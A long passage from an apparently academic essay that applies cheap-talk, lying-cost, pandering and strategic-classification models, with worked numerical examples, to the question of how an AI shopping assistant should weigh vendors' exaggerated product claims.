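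But suppose the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good, and also one time in three when it isn't. This is the copying example with *g* = 1/3, so a recommendation of reform 2 is right with probability 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. The lawmaker is then indifferent and passes it half the time. A half chance of reform 2 is worth 1 to the think tank, the same as reform 1 passing for certain, so the think tank gains nothing by changing its advice. When it recommends reform 1, the lawmaker can be sure that reform 1 is good. Lipnowski and Ravid conclude that a sender like this gains credibility by making its most self-serving message less informative.

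The arrangement is wasteful, since the lawmaker often rejects good advice. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) proves that when the sender's wishes don't depend on the truth, cheap talk is efficient only if it brings about the sender's favorite action with certainty. The arrangement also requires the sender to have more than one acceptable outcome to trade between. A vendor with one product has only one, since it always wants a yes and the only alternative is a no. Wolitzky notes that in such cases every equilibrium is uninformative.

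The think tank also might not keep to its part. It is indifferent between its two messages, yet it has to mix them in proportions that depend on a truth it doesn't care about. Wolitzky points out that even a slight private preference for one message might then decide what it says. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, adds small random preferences of this kind and finds that persuasion is generically impossible when the sender's preferences are statistically independent of the receiver's. Free claims are more reliable when the party has its own reason to care whether they are true.

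### Claims about fit

A vendor has a reason to be truthful when it must deal with the customers that a false claim brings in. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), a paper on the difference between advising and selling, notes that the buyer's and the merchant's goals often align when a product fits and can diverge when it doesn't. How far they diverge depends on who bears the consequences of a mismatch.

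Suppose, for illustration, that a customer who stays is worth £300 to the vendor, and one who finds the software unsuitable costs it £100 in support and refunds. If a share *s* of the customers attracted by a false claim would stay anyway, the claim is profitable when 300*s* > 100(1 − *s*), or when *s* is above 25%. A vendor whose software handles only British tax rules therefore won't claim to serve American charities, because hardly any of them would stay, so the assistant can believe the vendor's claim about which country it serves.

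"Ideal for charities" fails this condition, although it also looks like a claim about fit. Many charities can manage with ordinary accounting software, so most of the customers the claim attracted would stay. The vendor would profit even if the treasurer would have been better off elsewhere.

Fit claims also lose credibility when the vendor loses nothing from a mismatch, for instance because it charges a year's fee in advance and refuses refunds. The owner of a website that earns money from visits has even less reason to care whether the site suits the visitor. Honest fit claims help the assistant more with filtering than with ranking, because even the worst vendor that supports British tax rules can truthfully say so.

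### Claims that law or conscience makes costly

Some vendors won't tell a lie, or won't tell a large one, even when they would profit from it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds this reluctance to Crawford and Sobel's model. Lying reduces the sender's payoff by an amount that grows faster than the size of the lie, and a number *k* scales this loss. The loss might come from the risk of a penalty, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. In Kartik's main example, with scores running from 0 to 1, claims can be informative as long as *b* is less than *k* + 1/4, compared with 1/4 for free claims.

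Take a vendor that wants a rating 50 points above its true score, which would make free claims worthless, and set *k* to 1. A lie of a given size then hurts the vendor as much as a rating that misses its wish by the same distance. Kartik's equations give these claims:

| True score | Claimed score |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 35 |
| 30 | about 67 |
| anything above about 39 | 100 |

Nearly every vendor exaggerates, but the assistant can correct for this by translating a claim of 35 back into a score of 10. A vendor that told the truth would be underrated, because the assistant would discount its claim too. Vendors that score above 39 all claim 100, the highest claim available, so the assistant can't tell them apart. Kartik proves that when the truth is the claim that carries the smallest penalty for the best vendor, some top vendors will still make identical claims, however heavy the penalty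 for lying. An assistant that has to name two or three products can therefore use the claims to rule out the worst vendors, but not to choose among those that remain.

The law can penalize a false claim only when the claim is definite enough to be false. A buyer could complain or seek a refund if "produces the annual return that the charity regulator requires" proved untrue, but could hardly do either over "ideal for charities". Kartik suggests treating a vague statement as a lie only to the extent that its most favorable reading is false. In that version of the model, the reader's best response to a vague statement is to assume the lowest quality it allows.

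When a language model writes the page, the restraint on lying comes partly from the model's training rather than the vendor's conscience. Tang and colleagues gave five models the same one-sentence instruction and counted the claims that contradicted the evidence each seller had seen. By the final round, descriptions written by Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.7 such claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while those by the other four models averaged at most 0.8. The restraint on lying may therefore depend on which model a vendor uses. But an assistant that rewards exaggeration gives vendors a reason to choose a model that exaggerates.

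### Comparisons

Employers discount a professor who calls every student excellent, but they may believe the same professor's ranking of two students. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) explains that a ranking is good news about one student and bad news about the other, so the professor can't use it to exaggerate the merits of both. The ranking is credible if the professor and the employer both want the better student to get the better treatment, even if they disagree about how good that treatment should be.

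Wolitzky gives an example with a seller who has two products and a buyer who wants at most one. The values to the buyer of each product and of buying nothing are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without information, the buyer expects either product to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller says which product is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, and buys two-thirds of the time. The seller cares only about making a sale, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong product.

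A vendor could likewise admit that its software is better at donation tracking than at payroll. This helps a treasurer with many donors and no staff to pay, but it reveals little about how the vendor compares with its rivals, because a vendor that is poor at both could truthfully make the same claim. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a complete ranking of many independent items reveals almost everything about them, since the middle item on a long list is probably of middling quality. But a vendor's features are not independent. A badly run company is likely to be weak throughout, so the feature it ranks in the middle may be bad.

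Comparisons also need roughly equal stakes. If a stock analyst earns more for promoting one stock, the analyst's ranking of it is suspect, and so is a vendor's choice for first place in its own "best" list. Unequal stakes are easier to handle when the listener knows about them. In *Clearly Biased Experts* (2008), Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that an expert whose motives are known can still be credible when trading one matter off against another. That result relies on the same kind of indifference as the think tank example, so Wolitzky's doubt applies to it too.

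Most product pages don't make sellers choose between claims. Tang and colleagues limited descriptions to 300 characters, and sellers used the space to claim more and more data fields. A registry could force a choice by letting each vendor name only two strengths from a list of twelve. For that choice to be informative, vendors would still have to believe that the assistant didn't favor any of the twelve.

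### Telling the assistant what it already favors

An adviser who knows which option the listener leans toward has a reason to slant a comparison in its favor, even when the two agree about which option is better. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) call this *pandering* in *Pandering to Persuade*. In their model, the adviser and the listener get the same value from whichever project the listener picks, but the listener can also reject both projects and take an outside option that is worth nothing to the adviser.

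Their numerical example fits a vendor with two products. A general accounting package is worth either 1 or 7 to the treasurer, and a charity edition is worth either 4 or 6. Each product's two values are equally likely, and only the vendor knows which is the true one. If the outside option, a rival's product, is worth 5 or less, the vendor honestly names its better product, the assistant accepts the advice, and the treasurer gets 6 on average.

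Now suppose the rival's product is worth 5.2. An honest vendor would name the general package when it was worth 7 and the charity edition when the general package was worth 1. In the second case, the charity edition would be worth only 5 on average, so the assistant would always turn it down and recommend the rival's product. The vendor would therefore do better to name the general package even when it was worse than the charity edition.

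In equilibrium, the vendor always names the general package when it is worth 7. When the two products are worth 1 and 4, it also names the general package one time in three. Because it names the charity edition less often in that weak case, the edition's average value when named rises to exactly 5.2. The assistant accepts the charity edition one time in four and the general package every time. The treasurer's average falls to 5.75, so a slightly better rival has made the treasurer worse off. If the rival's product is worth more than 5.5, the vendor's advice has no influence.

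The vendor panders toward the product that sounds better once someone has named it the best, which need not be the product with the higher average. Here the general package averages 4 and the charity edition 5. Che and colleagues also apply the idea to academic hiring. A department may recommend a candidate from a lesser-known school only when that candidate is much better than one from a famous school, because the dean is harder to convince about the lesser-known school.

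Advice that goes against the assistant's leaning is therefore better evidence than advice that agrees with it. In the example, the vendor recommends the charity edition only when it is the better product, but sometimes recommends the general package when it isn't. A vendor that has worked out which feature an assistant favors, as Wu and colleagues' rewriting systems did, can lead with that feature even if it isn't the vendor's strongest.

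If the assistant committed in advance to accepting the general package every time and the charity edition one time in four, the vendor could name the better product honestly, and the treasurer's average would rise to about 6.1. The assistant would have to keep to that rate for the charity edition even though the rival's product was better on average. In Che and colleagues' fuller model, where values vary continuously, some pandering remains even under the best rule of this kind.

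### Would a worse vendor copy the sentence?

For any field in a profile, the assistant's developer can ask whether a low-quality party would gain by copying the sentence there. Applied to an accounting vendor's profile, the question gives different answers for sentences that look much alike:

| Sentence | Would a worse vendor gain by copying it? | What the assistant can use it for |
|---|---|---|
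| "Ideal for charities" | Yes, because many charities would stay anyway | Nothing |
| "Handles British tax rules only" | No, if unsuitable customers leave and cost it money | Ruling the vendor in or out |
| "Better at donation tracking than payroll" | Only if it knows that the assistant favors donation tracking | Matching the vendor to a treasurer's needs, but not comparing it with rivals |
| "Produces the regulator's annual return" | Yes, unless it fears a complaint or won't lie | Some evidence of quality, depending on how many vendors are restrained |

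A refund offer can pass the test too, but as a costly signal and not as a free claim.

The developer has to ask whether a claim will still be informative once the assistant uses it to rank vendors. Few vendors today admit to being poor at payroll, and the admission is believable partly because they gain nothing from it. If an assistant began to rank candid vendors higher, every vendor would soon admit to some weakness that customers don't care about.

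## How much weight should a claim get when some parties exaggerate more than others?

Suppose a few vendors of poor software claim that it produces the regulator's annual return, while others with equally poor software are too careful to make that claim. The claim is then unreliable but still informative, and the assistant has to decide how much weight to give it. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this decision in a general model, and one of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites partly on text the owners wrote.

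### Equal exaggeration does no harm

Let *n* be the true score of a vendor's software for charities and *x* the score that its page implies. The assistant rates the vendor by multiplying *x* by a weight *b* and adding a constant. Each extra point of exaggeration therefore raises the vendor's rating by *b*. The cost of exaggerating grows with the square of the amount, so the vendor stops when one more point would cost more than *b*. In Frankel and Kartik's model this gives

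*x* = *n* + *m* × *b* × *g*.

Here *g* is the vendor's gaming ability, which covers its skill, resources and willingness to exaggerate. The number *m* is higher when this kind of claim is easier for anyone to inflate and when the stakes are higher. It would therefore grow if more buyers relied on assistants, even if writing a page became no easier.

If every vendor has the same *g*, they all exaggerate by the same amount, which the assistant can subtract. Take two products that deserve scores of 60 and 50. If both vendors add 20 points, their pages imply 80 and 70, which is still the right order, and subtracting 20 recovers the true scores. But if the better product's vendor adds 5 points and the other adds 25, the pages imply 65 and 75. The assistant can't tell which vendor exaggerated more, so it subtracts the average of 15 from both. That gives 50 and 60, which ranks the worse product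 first.

Even if every vendor exaggerates, that alone is not a reason to ignore what vendors write. But subtracting the expected exaggeration fails once many vendors make the highest claim available, as in Kartik's model of lying costs.

### A worked example

The cost of relying on the claim can be worked out for a simple case. Measure quality and gaming ability on scales where each has a variance of 1, assume that the two are unrelated, and let the assistant subtract the average exaggeration. With *n* and *g* measured from their averages, the error in a vendor's rating is

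*b*(*n* + *mbg*) − *n* = −(1 − *b*)*n* + *mb*²*g*.

Because *n* and *g* are unrelated, the average squared error is the sum of two parts:

loss = (1 − *b*)² + *m*²*b*⁴.

The first part comes from giving real differences in quality too little weight. The second comes from differences in exaggeration, and it grows with the fourth power of *b* because a higher weight makes vendors exaggerate more and makes each point of exaggeration count for more.

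An assistant that ignores the claim rates every vendor as average and has a loss of 1. When *m* is 1, full weight (*b* = 1) makes the differences in exaggeration as large as the differences in quality. The table compares this case with one where claims are ten times as easy to inflate. The values of *m* are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Weight, *m* = 1 | Loss, *m* = 1 | Weight, *m* = 10 | Loss, *m* = 10 |
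|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the claim | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Believe it fully | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 100.00 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

A rule is a *fixed point* if it is the best way to read the data produced under it. When vendors respond to a weight *b*, the best weight for estimating their true quality from their pages is 1/(1 + *m*²*b*²). At the fixed point, this equals *b*, so *b* is 0.68 for *m* = 1 and exactly 0.20 for *m* = 10.

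A developer who studied pages from before any assistant read them would believe the claim fully, because those pages would be honest and the statistics would support a weight of 1. Once vendors have responded to this rule, it is no better than ignoring the pages when *m* is 1, and a hundred times worse than ignoring them when *m* is 10.

Even the best rule also works less well when claims are ten times as easy to inflate. The best weight removes 71% of the assistant's initial uncertainty about quality when *m* is 1, but only 23% when *m* is 10. The claim is still somewhat useful, but the assistant now has to rely mostly on other evidence.

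### Writing tools and the gap between vendors

Language models make pages easier to inflate, which raises *m*, but they may also make vendors more alike in gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik show that, for a given correlation between quality and gaming ability, the best weight depends only on *m* times the spread in gaming ability, divided by the spread in quality. If a new writing tool made inflation ten times easier but cut the spread in gaming ability to a tenth, the assistant would be no worse off.

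Whether the differences shrink depends partly on which tool each party uses. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to improve 50 résumés from people in the right occupation and 50 from people in other occupations, then scored the résumés with an open-source screening program. For a product manager's job, rewrites by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 raised unqualified applicants' scores until they were similar to those of qualified applicants who had not used a model. Rewrites by cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo made little difference on average. An employer who trusted the scores would have been selecting partly for access to a better model.

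Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer run every submitted résumé through a language model and consider both versions. A second rewrite changes little, so an applicant who has already used a good model gains almost nothing from the employer's rewrite, while one who hasn't can catch up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme makes hiring fairer and more accurate when the employer sets its threshold so that no unqualified applicant passes.

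An assistant could likewise rewrite all the vendors' pages with a single model before comparing them. That would even out differences in polish but not in honesty, because a faithful rewrite keeps a false claim about donation receipts. Cohen and colleagues assume that applicants change only their style, and they instructed their models not to add facts. Vendors don't have to give their models that instruction, and the sellers in *Toolflation* had no such instruction.

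The worked example also assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that less scrupulous sellers on a sales platform also cut corners on the product. If *m* is 1 and the correlation between quality and gaming ability is −0.5, the loss at the fixed point rises from 0.32 to 0.53, and the loss at the best weight rises from 0.29 to 0.43. If the correlation is +0.5, so that better vendors tend to exaggerate more, both losses fall to about 0.15, because exaggeration then tends to favor the better vendors.

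### Why the best weight is below the fixed point

The weight that lets the assistant read the current pages most accurately is not the best one to use. Frankel and Kartik explain why by splitting the loss into two parts: the error that would remain even if the assistant read those pages as well as possible, and the extra error from reading them less well than it could.

At the fixed point, the second part is zero. With *m* at 1, suppose the developer lowers the weight by 0.01. The assistant now reads the pages slightly less well than it could, which raises the loss by about 0.0004. But vendors also exaggerate less, so the pages become more informative, which lowers the loss by about 0.0064. The reduction is about sixteen times the increase. The ratio is even larger for smaller changes, because the reduction is proportional to the change, while the increase is proportional to its square. Economists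 call this a first-order gain against a second-order loss.

As the weight falls further, the harm grows faster than the benefit, and below 0.59 further cuts do more harm than good. Frankel and Kartik prove that when quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight stays above 79% of the fixed-point weight, however easy the claim is to inflate. Most of the reduction from full weight therefore comes from recognizing that vendors respond, and a smaller part from deliberately going below the weight the data support.

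That smaller part requires the developer to commit to a weight that its own statistics will show to be too low. Once the assistant uses a weight of 0.59, vendors exaggerate less on their pages, and an analyst who studied the new pages would correctly find that 0.74 is the right weight for them. But if the developer then raised the weight to 0.74, vendors would exaggerate more again, and the improvement would disappear.

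Commitment helps more when the worst vendors exaggerate most. If the correlation between quality and exaggeration is −0.5, commitment cuts the loss by almost a fifth, from 0.53 to 0.43, compared with about a tenth when the two are unrelated. Frankel and Kartik describe one extreme case in which the correlation approaches −1. There, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the claim, while the best weight gives almost perfect accuracy.

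### What periodic retraining does

Few developers look for a fixed point, but regular retraining on recent data can lead to one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this process for any prediction that changes what it predicts, such as a traffic forecast that leads drivers to avoid a road predicted to be busy. Strategic classification is a special case. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable", or at a fixed point, if it is still the best predictor of the data that appear after its release. They prove conditions under which repeated retraining reaches such a model, and under which its loss is close to the smallest possible.

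In the worked example, each retraining replaces *b* with 1/(1 + *m*²*b*²) after vendors have finished responding. If *m* is 1 and the starting weight is 1, the next weights are 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and they eventually settle at 0.68. At that weight, the loss is 0.32, fairly close to the lowest possible loss of 0.29.

With *m* at 10, retraining never settles on a weight. A weight of 1 leads vendors to inflate their pages so much that the next model learns a weight of 0.01. Vendors then have almost no reason to exaggerate, so they write honest pages, and the model after that learns a weight of 0.99. The assistant keeps alternating between giving vendors' claims almost no weight and giving them almost full weight. In this example, retraining settles only if *m* is below 2.

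The developer can prevent the swings by moving only part of the way to the newly learned weight each time. With a halfway move, the weights settle at 0.20 even when *m* is 10. Mixing older data into each round of training might have a similar effect. But this only reaches the fixed point. The developer can't tell from data collected under one weight how vendors would behave under another, so finding the best weight would require keeping different weights in place long enough for vendors to respond, then comparing the results against an independent measure of quality.

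### Several assistants reading the same page

A vendor usually publishes one web page for every assistant, so it responds to the weight that assistants typically give its claims. A small assistant that lowers its own weight hardly changes what the vendor writes. With *m* at 1, its loss would be:

| Weight used by the other assistants | Small assistant uses 0.59 | Small assistant reads the pages as well as it can |
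|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Whatever the others do, the small assistant is more accurate if it reads the pages as well as it can. If every assistant does this, they all end up at 0.68 with a loss of 0.32, although all would do better at 0.59. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about banks using credit scores and colleges using test results. A college that deliberately gave test scores too little weight would admit worse students without changing how applicants prepare. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government rule or an agreement among competitors could improve accuracy in such markets.

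*Performative Power* (2022) defines a measure of a firm's ability to steer the people it makes predictions about, and finds that competition reduces it. When firms offer perfect substitutes and compete for the same participants, having just two firms can be enough to eliminate this ability. Assistants are in a somewhat different situation because a vendor wants exposure on all of them, rather than choosing one over another. A very large assistant might therefore keep considerable influence over how vendors write, and could gain from giving their claims less weight even if its rivals didn't do the same.

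How a claim reaches the assistant also matters. A seller that uploads a product feed to OpenAI writes it for ChatGPT and will respond to ChatGPT's rule, so OpenAI could commit to a lower weight on that text without help from its competitors. OpenAI has less control over what the same seller writes on its public website.

### Several kinds of evidence

Lowering a claim's weight doesn't help when an assistant ranks vendors on that claim alone. Multiplying every vendor's score by 0.59 instead of 0.68 leaves them in the same order, so each vendor has as much to gain from exaggerating as before. Frankel and Kartik's result applies where the outcome changes gradually with the score, for example where a slightly higher score makes a recommendation slightly more likely. In a strict ranking, a lower weight helps only if the assistant has other evidence that can then count for more.

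*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the model to several features. Its main example is a credit score. A consumer can spread spending over several cards, which makes each card look less heavily used without making the consumer more likely to repay. In the model, a scoring company combines the features into a single number, and a lender sees only that number.

Consider two features of a vendor's page: the product description and a list of charities that use the software. Suppose that, without any gaming, each would equal the vendor's true quality plus an unrelated random error, and that quality and both errors have a variance of 1. Vendors differ in their ability to inflate both features, but the differences are twice as large for the description. Solving Ball's equations for this case gives:

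| Arrangement | Weight on customer list | Weight on description | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vendor exaggerates | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 |
| The reader sees both features and can't commit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.377 |
| The reader sees only a score with weights fixed in advance | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.376 |
| The reader sees both features and commits to a rule | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.375 |

In every arrangement where some vendors exaggerate more than others, the assistant gives descriptions less weight because it can't tell how much of an impressive description is exaggeration. It can subtract the average inflation, so a feature that every vendor inflates equally would keep its full weight, even if the inflation were heavy.

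When the score is in use, the data would support weights of 0.33 on the list and 0.29 on the description. By design, the score puts more weight than that on the list and less on the description. The extra weight on the list keeps the score right on average, so the reader has no reason to correct it.

Ball also finds that the more accurately a feature signals quality, the further the scoring company should set its weight below what the data support. An accurate feature deserves more weight overall, but a large weight gives vendors a stronger reason to inflate that feature, so there is more exaggeration to prevent.

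Better weights reduce the loss only slightly in this example, from 0.377 to 0.375. Having the second feature matters far more, since the loss would be 0.55 with the customer list alone. A developer with limited time would therefore do better to look for another source of evidence, even one that vendors can inflate, than to fine-tune the weights for the evidence it already has. Still, Ball cites a field experiment in which a rule designed to account for manipulation outperformed one trained without accounting for it, so better weights can have a measurable effect.

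Ball's score also partly solves the commitment problem. Once vendors have toned down their descriptions, a reader who sees the features will be tempted to give the description more weight. Showing the reader only the total prevents this, because the total doesn't reveal which feature produced it. A developer could copy this arrangement by having one component read the pages and pass only a score to the model that makes the recommendation. Many assistants instead give that model the pages themselves, so it can reweigh the vendors' words for every answer. However, a model that sees only a score can't explain to the treasurer why one product suits a charity, and the developer must still resist changing the weights inside the scoring component.

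Keeping the weights secret could help or hurt accuracy. Ball points out that secrecy may improve accuracy if it reduces every party's expected gain from distortion equally. But if parties form different beliefs about the rule, their distortions may differ more than before, and differences in distortion destroy information. Secrecy also hinders vendors who guess the weights more than vendors who experiment to find them, so it may widen the gap in gaming ability.

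### Where the advice stops

Frankel and Kartik's result concerns linear rules, in which each extra point on the page adds the same amount to the rating. In their 2020 slides on the model, they say that nonlinear rules can typically do better, but that linear ones are simpler and easier to verify and commit to. Ball constructs a nonlinear rule that beats every linear one when vendors' gaming abilities differ enough. The rule punishes any vendor whose feature doesn't exactly equal one of two values, and he considers it unrealistic.

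In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) allow any rule and let some parties falsify scores more easily than others. They find that the best rule may even call for some parties to submit a false score. In several important cases, though, a rule based only on submitted scores is as good as any other. According to Ball, adding random noise to a linear score doesn't help unless the parties dislike risk.

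The advice to use a lower weight also depends on the assumption that gaming is pure waste. If a vendor responds to the assistant's rule by improving its software, a higher weight may be better because it encourages improvement. If the developer also cares about the money vendors spend on gaming, the weight should be even lower.

Sometimes gaming ability is part of what the user wants. If the treasurer asks for a marketing agency, one that is good at promoting itself may also be good at promoting the charity. Frankel and Kartik calculate how much the user must care about gaming ability before the advice reverses. When *m* is 1 and the two traits are unrelated, the best weight is above the fixed point if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the user wants. When *m* is 10, the threshold is about 73%.

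Lowering the weight on a claim takes *m* as given, whereas audits could reduce *m* by making exaggeration harder. The assistant also doesn't need to lower the weight on a claim that better vendors can make more easily than worse ones, a requirement known as Spence's condition. Every vendor may still exaggerate, but better vendors will make higher claims, so the assistant can work out each vendor's true quality.

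## What does a ranking rule trained to expect gaming cost honest parties?

An assistant that expects vendors to exaggerate can give their claims less weight, or it can keep the weight and require a higher score. For one common type of gaming cost, requiring a higher score can remove every error that exaggeration causes, but good vendors then have to exaggerate too in order to reach it.

### How far to raise the bar

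Hardt and colleagues obtain this result when gaming costs are *separable*. Roughly, this means that every profile has a price, and a party that changes its profile pays the difference between the new price and the old one. Books work this way, since going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever 50 books cost. In symbols, the cost of moving from *x* to *y* is

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)},

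where *c*₁ values the profile a party starts with and *c*₂ the one it ends with. Moving to a cheaper profile is free.

This makes the Jury's problem much simpler. A rejected party will move to whichever accepted profile is easiest to reach, so only the difficulty of reaching that profile matters. The Jury loses nothing by accepting every profile that is at least as hard to reach, so it only has to choose a difficulty threshold. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm takes labelled examples from before anyone gamed the rule, calculates which parties would reach each possible threshold, and keeps the threshold with the fewest errors.

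Suppose (with invented numbers) that software deserves a place on the treasurer's shortlist if its true score for charities is at least 60 out of 100. A place is worth 2 to the vendor, and each point of inflation reduces that gain by 0.1, so a vendor will add up to 20 points to get in. If the cutoff is 60, every vendor at 40 or above gets a place. If the cutoff is 80, a vendor at 60 will add the 20 points it needs but a vendor at 59 won't add 21, so exactly the vendors that deserve a place get one.

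However, a vendor whose true score is 65 now has to inflate it by 15 points, at a cost of 1.5, to get the place it deserves. The assistant rejects the vendor if it publishes an accurate page.

The bar has to rise as the cost of inflating a score falls. At 0.05 per point, vendors can add 40 points, so the bar has to be 100, the top of the scale. At 0.04, even a bar of 100 lets in every vendor above 50. At 0.02, vendors can add 100 points, so the bar would have to be 160 and no threshold works. The rule therefore fails well before the cost of inflation reaches zero.

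### The burden on good vendors

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what such a rule costs the people it is supposed to accept. Their *social burden* is the least that a qualified party must spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified parties. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and inflation costs 0.1 per point, the example gives:

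| Bar | Who gets in | Wrong verdicts, share of all vendors | Good vendors that must inflate | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 40 | 20% | None | 0 |
| 70 | Above 50 | 10% | 25% | 0.125 |
| 80 | Above 60 | None | 50% | 0.5 |

Raising the bar to 70 removes half the errors and imposes a quarter of the full burden, while removing the rest of the errors adds the remaining three quarters.

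Milli and colleagues prove that if it is always harder to look more likely to qualify, any rule more accurate than the best rule designed without gaming in mind also imposes a higher burden. They argue that the right bar is often somewhere between the one set without gaming in mind and the most accurate one. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid may find it very hard to change their records, but false claims use up aid that others need.

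They also suggest raising the bar gradually, because parties take time to learn how to game a rule. Self-published romance authors, for instance, used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. A developer that set the bar at 80 on the first day would reject good vendors that had not yet learned to inflate their pages.

A developer that cannot commit to a rule may end up with a lower bar anyway. In the example, every bar from 70 to 80 is a fixed point. When the bar is 70, every vendor with a true score between 50 and 70 shows exactly 70. Half of them deserve a place, so the assistant gains nothing by rejecting the whole group.

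### When inflation is cheaper for some vendors

The bar of 80 gives perfect verdicts only because inflation costs every vendor the same. Suppose that it still costs established vendors 0.1 per point but costs small ones 0.2, so small vendors can add only 10 points. The right bar is then 80 for established vendors and 70 for small ones. If the assistant can't tell the two groups apart, it has to use one bar for both. A bar of 75 lets in established vendors with true scores as low as 55 and shuts out small vendors with true scores below 65.

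Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that any sensible rule wrongly accepts only members of the group that can game it more easily and wrongly rejects only members of the group that finds gaming harder. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee of near-optimal accuracy no longer holds, even if the developer knows exactly how hard gaming is for each group.

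A vendor that refuses to exaggerate is an extreme case of high gaming costs, because no reward would persuade it to add a point to its score. With the bar at 80, it gets a place only if its true score is 80 or more.

Helping the vendors with higher costs can leave them worse off. Suppose most vendors are small, so the developer makes the fewest errors with a bar of 70. It then gives small vendors a writing tool that halves their cost to 0.1. Since all vendors now have the same cost, the developer can raise the bar to 80 and make no errors. But a small vendor at 65 now pays 1.5 for its place instead of 1.0, and an established vendor at 65 pays 1.5 instead of 0.5. No vendor of either kind is better off. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can have this effect, with only the decision maker gaining.

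A high threshold can also treat groups unequally, even when inflating their claims is equally hard for each group. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If a lender raised its threshold to guard against gaming, creditworthy black applicants would on average have to raise their scores more than creditworthy white applicants. Milli and colleagues assumed how hard it is to raise a score and did not measure it, but under every assumption they tried, the gap in burden grew with the threshold. A good but new software vendor, with little evidence of its quality on its website, would have the same problem.

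### What a developer can learn and compute

A single score with a single bar is easy to work with, but Hardt and colleagues prove that with other kinds of cost, even getting close to the best rule can be NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. The difficulty arises because when the Jury accepts one profile, every party near it can change its own profile to match, deserving or not, so the Jury can't decide on profiles one at a time. The result holds even if the Jury knows every party's true label.

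A developer might settle for a rule that it can't improve by changing its verdict on any single profile. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding even such a rule is as hard as a well-known family of local search problems with no known efficient solution. They also show that, in performative prediction generally, a developer with one weight to set can reach a fixed point by moving partway at each retraining. With many weights, if the response to the rule is slightly stronger than simple retraining can handle, the number of retraining steps needed can grow exponentially with the number of weights. Whether fixed points are that hard to find in Hardt and colleagues' original game is an open question.

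The developer also needs enough examples to learn from. Learning theorists measure this need by the *VC dimension* of a family of rules, the largest number of cases the family can label in every possible combination. The higher it is, the more examples the developer needs, and if it is infinite, no number of examples can guarantee a good rule.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) calculates this dimension after parties have responded to the rule. With separable costs, it is at most 2, whatever family of rules the developer starts with. For rules that add up *d* weighted features, it is at most *d* + 1 if a given change costs every party the same. If the cost of a change can vary freely from party to party, the dimension can be infinite with only two features.

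Gaming can make even a very simple family of rules impossible to learn. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) give an example in which parties are points on a line and each can move a short distance. Each set of whole numbers from 1 to *n* has its own rule, which accepts only points slightly above the numbers in that set. The exact distance above them is different for each rule, so no two rules accept the same point and the family's VC dimension is 1.

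If one party sits a third above each whole number and each party can move by up to a third, a party can reach an accepted point exactly when the whole number just below it is in the rule's set. The rules can therefore label these *n* parties in every possible way, and a refined version of the construction makes the dimension infinite.

Rules used in practice do not have codes hidden in their decimal places. Filmus and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if ordinary arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms are enough to describe both the rules and the possible moves. This result covers linear rules, many decision trees and common neural networks. It may not cover a vendor's possible rewrites of a web page, because nobody has a formula for the set of pages a vendor would be willing to publish.

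### When the response improves the product

The social burden counts all the effort that vendors make to reach the bar, including any that improves their software. If some of the effort does improve the software, the bar doesn't have to rise as far. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a single score, the best bar then lies between the original one and the fully raised one, which means between 60 and 80 in the example. The proof assumes that a party that moves to a new profile becomes as likely to qualify as the parties that already had it. That is plausible for a student who takes a course, but not for a vendor that copies a rival's product page.

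A developer might hope to choose a rule that makes improving more worthwhile than gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when this is possible. In one of their examples, a review site ranks restaurants by ratings and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both numbers at once.

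The same reasoning applies to an assistant that scores vendors on their product pages and their reviews. Suppose an hour spent improving the software adds 2 points to each score, an hour of copywriting adds 3 points to the page score alone, and an hour spent arranging fake reviews adds 3 points to the review score alone. If the assistant counts only the page, a vendor gains more from copywriting (3 points an hour) than from improving the software (2 points). If it adds the two scores together, improving the software gains the most, at 4 points an hour compared with 3 for either alternative, even though it isn't the fastest way to raise either score.

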